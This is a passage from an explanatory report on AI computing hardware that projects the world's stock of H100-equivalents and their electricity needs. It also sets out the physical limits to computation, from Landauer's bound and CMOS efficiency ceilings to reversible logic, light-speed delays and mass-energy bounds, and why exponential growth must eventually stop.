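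The difference greatly affects the total. About 13 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025, bringing the world's stock to 20 million. The table shows two simple projections from there. In the first, the computing power sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold. In the second, it grows 2.5-fold in 2026, then follows Vanguard's spending figures, with computing per dollar improving 1.35-fold a year. Both leave out old chips that owners retire.

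| End of year | Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | Spending levels off after 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 140 million | 120 million |
| 2028 | 350 million | 210 million |
| 2029 | 870 million | 330 million |
| 2030 | 2.2 billion | 500 million |

There probably wouldn't be enough electricity for the first path. OpenAI's data centers needed about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. If efficiency improves by a third every year, the chips sold in 2030 alone would need about 350 gigawatts, more than a quarter of present US generating capacity. On the second path, they would need about 45 gigawatts, still nearly twice the gas plant capacity the United States added each year between 2000 and 2010.

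Yet a slowdown like the one in the second path would leave enough chips for the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run that Epoch AI thought in 2024 would be feasible. That run needs about 20 million H100-equivalents, or 4% of the stock the second path reaches in 2030.

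## Limits set by physics

The electricity those chips would need depends on how much energy each operation takes, and physics sets a minimum for that energy. Physics also limits how quickly signals can cross a machine and how much computing a given mass can do. Today's machines are within a factor of a few hundred of the nearest of these limits and more than a factor of 10³⁰ from the farthest.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

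In 1961, Rolf Landauer showed that a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains that there is a minimum because the laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state. If a computer sets a bit to 0 regardless of its earlier value, the difference between the two possible earlier states has to remain somewhere. If no other part of the computer records it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

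El Capitan performs 60.9 billion 64-bit operations per joule, so each one takes about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. That is nearly six billion times the minimum for erasing one bit, but a 64-bit operation involves many bits. DeBenedictis (2005), in *Reversible Logic for Supercomputing*, estimated that such an operation takes about 20,000 simple logic operations. If each of those erases one bit, the minimum is 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and El Capitan uses about 290,000 times as much.

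### How far present transistors can go

Engineers cannot close most of that gap with transistors of the present type. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the least energy such transistors could use (CMOS is the standard design for chips). They added the cost of switching transistors to the cost of charging the wires between them:

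energy per FLOP = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

N is the number of transistors that switch, and Q is the heat each one releases. C is the wires' capacitance per meter, L is the length of wire per transistor, and V is the voltage.

Q has to be well above Landauer's minimum. If the energy barrier that holds a bit in place were only kT ln 2 high, thermal noise would keep flipping the bit. Reliable storage needs a barrier 10 to 100 times as high, and present chips turn nearly all of that energy into heat at each switch. To estimate N, Ho and colleagues started from a circuit of about 300 transistors that multiplies 4-bit numbers. If a tenth of them switch at a time, N is 30, but control circuits could raise it to 3,000.

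Shrinking transistors doesn't make wires much more energy-efficient per meter. Wire capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimeter from 2007 to 2022. Shorter wires and lower voltages would save energy, but at very low voltages a transistor's "on" and "off" currents become hard to tell apart. With mid-range estimates, wires and transistors each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

Drawing random values from these ranges gave a central estimate for the ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five either way. The circuits that multiply numbers grow roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation would need 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The 16-bit ceiling would be about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. By the same rule, the 64-bit ceiling would be about 300 times El Capitan's efficiency, though this comparison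 is rough because El Capitan's figure covers the whole machine and the ceiling covers only the chips. El Capitan is 290,000 times less efficient than Landauer's bound allows, and a machine at the 64-bit ceiling would still fall short of the bound by a factor of nearly 1,000.

The efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, hardware would reach the ceiling, a 207-fold improvement on the H100, after 16 years, around 2039. At the 34% a year that Pilz and colleagues measured for the leading AI machines, it would take until 2041. If the ceiling were wrong by a factor of five, either date would move by about five years.

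The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity could power at most about 10²² 16-bit operations, even if the hardware were free. Grok 4's training run cost about a dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the price can fall by a factor of at most 10,000. If computing per dollar kept improving 1.35-fold a year, it would reach this limit in about 31 years.

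### The argument for a limit near a zettaflop/s

DeBenedictis, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, wanted to know which problems would always be too large for ordinary chips. He assumed that the importance of a problem determines the budget, and took $100 million as typical for the largest scientific machines. Sandia's Red Storm supercomputer cost that much. It drew 2 megawatts, of which 750 kilowatts reached its processors. From this power and Landauer's bound, he calculated the fastest possible machine, then allowed for one loss after another:

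| Step | Special-purpose chips | Microprocessors |
|---|---|---|
| 750 kilowatts at kT ln 2 per logic operation | 2 × 10²⁶ logic operations/s | same |
| 20,000 logic operations per FLOP | 10 zettaflop/s | same |
| Fourfold loss from imperfect devices | 2.5 zettaflop/s | same |
| Microprocessors use about 1/125 of their power for arithmetic | 2.5 zettaflop/s | 20 exaflop/s |
| Hundredfold energy margin against thermal noise | 25 exaflop/s | 200 petaflop/s |

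The zettaflop/s figure comes from the theoretical part of the calculation. For actual transistors, the limit was 40 to 5,000 times lower. DeBenedictis thought simulating the Earth's climate properly would take a zettaflop/s, and so argued for developing a different kind of logic.

The result depends most on the fixed budget. LineShine, at 2.2 exaflop/s, is already 11 times faster than his limit for microprocessors, but it uses 21 times Red Storm's power. He allowed $10 billion for a major international project, which raises every figure a hundredfold. New Carlisle's computers can draw about 500 times as much power as Red Storm. By his figures, a site with that much power could reach about 100 exaflop/s with microprocessors or 13 zettaflop/s with special-purpose chips, both at 64-bit precision. Lower precision would raise these figures. His argument therefore sets a limit on computing per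 watt, and on a machine's speed only if its power is fixed.

His limit of 100 billion FLOP/s per watt for microprocessors has held so far. The most efficient machine on TOP500's June 2026 list, KAIROS in France, reached 73 billion. Lower estimates of the limit have been exceeded. *Overall Outbrief*, a summary of a 2005 workshop, used industry plans to derive a limit of 100 petaflop/s for $100 million. At Red Storm's ratio of power to cost, that is 50 billion FLOP/s per watt, which El Capitan has passed. Ho and colleagues cite another 2005 estimate, which put the maximum for the technology of the time at around 10 billion.

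KAIROS uses accelerators, which share control circuits among many arithmetic units and so put a larger part of their power into arithmetic than the microprocessors of 2005 did. It could be close to a real barrier only if its chips wasted as much power as those microprocessors. The limit for special-purpose chips is 12.5 trillion FLOP/s per watt, about 200 times El Capitan's efficiency. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a similar factor of 300, but the two figures are not fully independent because both rest on similar allowances for thermal noise.

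### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. The operation NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the input can be worked out from the output. AND gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so it loses information when it gives 0, which could have come from three different pairs of inputs.

A circuit can calculate AND without erasing information if it keeps the inputs. The Toffoli gate takes three inputs, passes the first two on unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts as 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible operations like this are enough for any computation.

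To save energy, the hardware must also recover the charge it uses. Today's chips discharge their transistors abruptly and lose the energy as heat, while a reversible chip would change its voltages gradually and return most of the energy to the power supply. Running the chip more slowly reduces the loss, so engineers often judge such circuits by the energy lost per operation multiplied by the time the operation takes.

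In 2005, DeBenedictis wrote that there was no known bound on computing per joule with reversible logic, but that nobody had built and measured a device that beat Landauer's limit. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2022) report that researchers at Yokohama National University had made working reversible chips from superconductors. Simulations predicted that the chips' energy losses would be below Landauer's limit even at their operating temperature of about 4 kelvins, and that the product of energy and time would be over 1,000 times lower than for the best transistors on the industry's roadmap. The slides include a factor of 1,000 for refrigeration, so if the advantage is only slightly more than 1,000, cooling would cancel nearly all of it.

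Markov was more skeptical. He wrote that superconducting circuits of this kind apparently could not be scaled up, and that ordinary chips lose 30–60% of their energy in wires and the circuits that boost signals along them. Correcting errors also uses energy, because it erases information. According to Lloyd, a computer that corrects ε errors a second must release at least ε × kT ln 2 watts. A practical reversible machine would therefore still use energy, but the amount would depend on its errors and resistance, with no fixed minimum per operation. This could remove the 207-fold ceiling on efficiency. Each gigawatt of electricity would then support more computation, but this would not determine how many gigawatts a machine could have.

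### Signals and the size of a machine

No signal can travel faster than light, so a signal takes at least D/c to cross a machine of diameter D, where c is the speed of light. All the machine's parts can therefore exchange information at most c/D times a second. An H100 runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, and light travels only 16 centimeters in one cycle.

| Diameter of machine | Least time to cross | H100 clock cycles in that time | Most crossings per second |
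|---|---|---|---|
| 16 centimeters | 0.5 nanoseconds | 1 | 1.8 billion |
| 1 kilometer | 3.3 microseconds | 6,100 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 kilometers | 3.3 milliseconds | 6.1 million | 300 |
| Earth's diameter | 42 milliseconds | 78 million | 24 |

Signals in optical fiber take about 1.5 times as long as light in a vacuum to cover the same distance, and network equipment adds delays that matter more than distance in today's training runs. A larger machine can still do more work, but its parts must work longer between exchanges of data.

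In 1988, David Fisher used the finite speed of signals to derive a limit on parallel computing, which Markov considers one of the few reasonably tight limits. Suppose a job takes T steps on one processor, and builders can fill space with as many processors as they like. In t steps, a signal can reach a number of processors proportional to t³, and each can do at most t steps of work. The total work is then at most proportional to t⁴, so the job needs at least about T^(1/4) steps. On a flat surface, it needs at least about T^(1/3) steps. Ignoring constant factors, a job of 10²⁴ steps takes at least a million steps in three dimensions and 100 million on a flat surface.

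Markov argues that this undermines Gustafson's assumption that N processors can do N times the work on a large enough problem. The objection is correct in principle but applies only to enormous machines. If a job must start and finish in one place within a time t, processors more than ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light, can't receive their instructions and return a result in time. For a one-second job, that distance is 150,000 kilometers, or nearly 12 times the Earth's diameter. For a 100-day job, it is almost 300 times Neptune's distance from the Sun.

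### A computer at the limits of physics

Lloyd asked how fast a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one liter could be if engineering did not matter. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had shown that a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the first, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Each logic operation requires such a change, so

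operations per second ≤ 2E/(πħ)

By E = mc², a kilogram of matter has 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy, which allows up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors makes each one slower and leaves the total rate unchanged. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit of mc²/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant, which is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for a kilogram. According to Lloyd, critics objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

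Jacob Bekenstein's bound concerns memory. A system with radius R and energy E can hold at most

bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

Bekenstein's bound for a kilogram in a liter is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate is far lower, 2 × 10³¹ bits, because he counted the states available to radiation with the same energy in the same volume. A black hole reaches Bekenstein's bound. A kilogram compressed into a black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ meters and hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, but it could still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

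Nobody could build anything like the one-liter machine with known technology. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvins. Even with only one error in 10¹⁰ operations, it would have to shed 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun radiates. Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

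An H100 has 80 billion transistors. If a tenth of them switch in every clock cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. Assuming its module weighs roughly a kilogram, that rate is below the limit for ordinary matter by a factor of nearly 10²¹ and below the ultimate limit by a factor of more than 10³¹.

These bounds scale with mass, so a two-kilogram machine may do twice as much as a one-kilogram machine. Gravity limits how compact a large machine can be. A sphere as dense as water would become a black hole if its radius exceeded about 400 million kilometers, and ordinary matter would collapse under its own weight long before reaching that size. Builders could avoid this by spreading the same mass over a larger volume, but signals would take longer to cross the machine.

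### How earlier limits fared

Markov's review gives reasons to distrust limits that depend on a particular technology. Chip makers print circuits with light, and by a 19th-century rule of optics, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers focused by the best lenses cannot form a spot smaller than about 69 nanometers. Chip makers still used this light to print 65-nanometer transistors by distorting the printing pattern so that the blurred image came out right, and they eventually extended the method to the 14-nanometer generation. This did not violate the rule, which limits the size of a focused spot rather than the size of the features that can be printed.

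The insulating layer in transistors became only a few atoms thick, so designers could not make it thinner. They changed the transistor's shape instead, wrapping a thicker layer around a raised fin of silicon.

Forecasters have also overlooked real limits. The industry once predicted in its roadmap that a generation of processors would run at 10 gigahertz, but they ran at 3–4 gigahertz. In 2004, Intel canceled a 4-gigahertz chip because cooling it would have been too awkward. Markov concludes that anyone who meets a limit should examine the assumptions behind it.

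For example, he wrote in his 2014 article that data centers could not keep doubling their electricity use every year, because power plants take time to build. The leading AI machines then doubled their electricity use every year from 2019 to 2025. A single machine can do this while it uses only a small part of the national supply, but the country's data centers as a whole cannot.

At the other extreme, Markov cites calculations by Lloyd and another physicist that would allow Moore's law to continue for 150 and 600 years. He considers these limits too loose to affect practical computers. The 207-fold ceiling for present transistors lies between these extremes. Its basis in thermal noise is solid, but a new kind of device could avoid the ceiling. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this by excluding reversible circuits and several other technologies from their estimate.

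### When one site would need all the electricity

Once chips stop becoming more efficient, the largest site's computing capacity can grow only as fast as its power.

New Carlisle's estimated 1,037 megawatts in November 2026 is a starting point for estimating how long growth in power could last. Reaching the world's average electricity generation, roughly 3,500 gigawatts, would take 11.7 doublings. Reaching the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 174 million gigawatts, would take 27.3. The table shows when power would reach each level at three doubling times: the 10 months measured since 2024, the 12 months of the longer record, and the 20 months implied by current construction plans.

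| Power one site would need | Every 10 months | Every 12 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State's peak demand, 31 gigawatts | 2030 | 2031 | 2035 |
| All the world's present electricity | 2036 | 2038 | 2046 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 2049 | 2054 | 2072 |
| The Sun's entire output | 2075 | 2085 | 2124 |

Including cooling would bring the dates in the first column forward by less than three months. The date in the second row could be later because the world will generate more electricity, but doubling the world's supply would add only one doubling time. Each trend must break by these dates at the latest, and will almost certainly break much earlier, because no single site will get all the world's electricity.

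Better efficiency would not extend the trend for long either. If all the sunlight reaching the Earth powered chips as efficient as present transistors allow, they could perform about 5 × 10³¹ 16-bit operations a second. That is 50 billion times the speed of Colossus 2, but the largest site would reach it before 2050 if its computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, the rate Epoch AI measured.

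### Why expansion into space does not save exponential growth

A civilization could seek energy and matter beyond the solar system, but if it can't expand faster than light, it can reach at most t light-years in t years. A sphere of that radius has a volume of (4/3)πc³t³, so if resources are spread evenly, the amount within reach grows at most as t³. Bostrom noted in 1997 that exponential growth must eventually overtake any quantity limited in this way, unless new physics changes the premises.

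After t years of expansion, the sphere's volume is proportional to t³, so its relative growth rate is 3/t per year, which falls over time. The reachable volume doubles each time t increases by 26%, which takes another 26 years after a century of expansion and another 260 years after a millennium. After the first 3.6 years, the volume grows more slowly than a quantity that doubles every ten months.

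Unused resources inside the sphere can prolong exponential growth, but not for long. Space near the Sun contains about four stars per 1,000 cubic light-years. If all of them were as bright as the Sun and expansion at light speed began in November 2026, a demand for power that doubled every ten months would reach the Sun's output in 2075. About ten years later, it would exceed the combined output of all the stars within reach.

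The argument also needs the bounds of Bekenstein and of Margolus and Levitin, because without them computing could keep growing inside a fixed region.

### The three readings of "no known upper limit"

Physics limits the computing power of any given mass, volume or supply of energy, so reading (a), that physics sets no bound on computing power, is false in those cases. It is also false for any given date, because only a finite region is within reach by then. These bounds rise as a machine gains matter and energy, so physics sets no single maximum for all time.

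Reading (b), that nobody knows of a general ceiling, holds for any machine people could build on Earth. A new processor brings its own mass and memory, and its own energy if the power supply grows too, so none of these laws prevents it from doing useful work. The exception is a processor so far away that its results would arrive too late. This sets a ceiling for any job with a deadline, but even for a one-second job, the maximum distance extends far beyond the Earth.

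Reading (c), that growth can continue at its present rate, is false in the long run. How soon growth would reach a physical limit depends almost entirely on its rate. The largest site's power use would match the Sun's output in 2075 if it doubled every ten months, but only after more than 400 years if it grew 10% a year.
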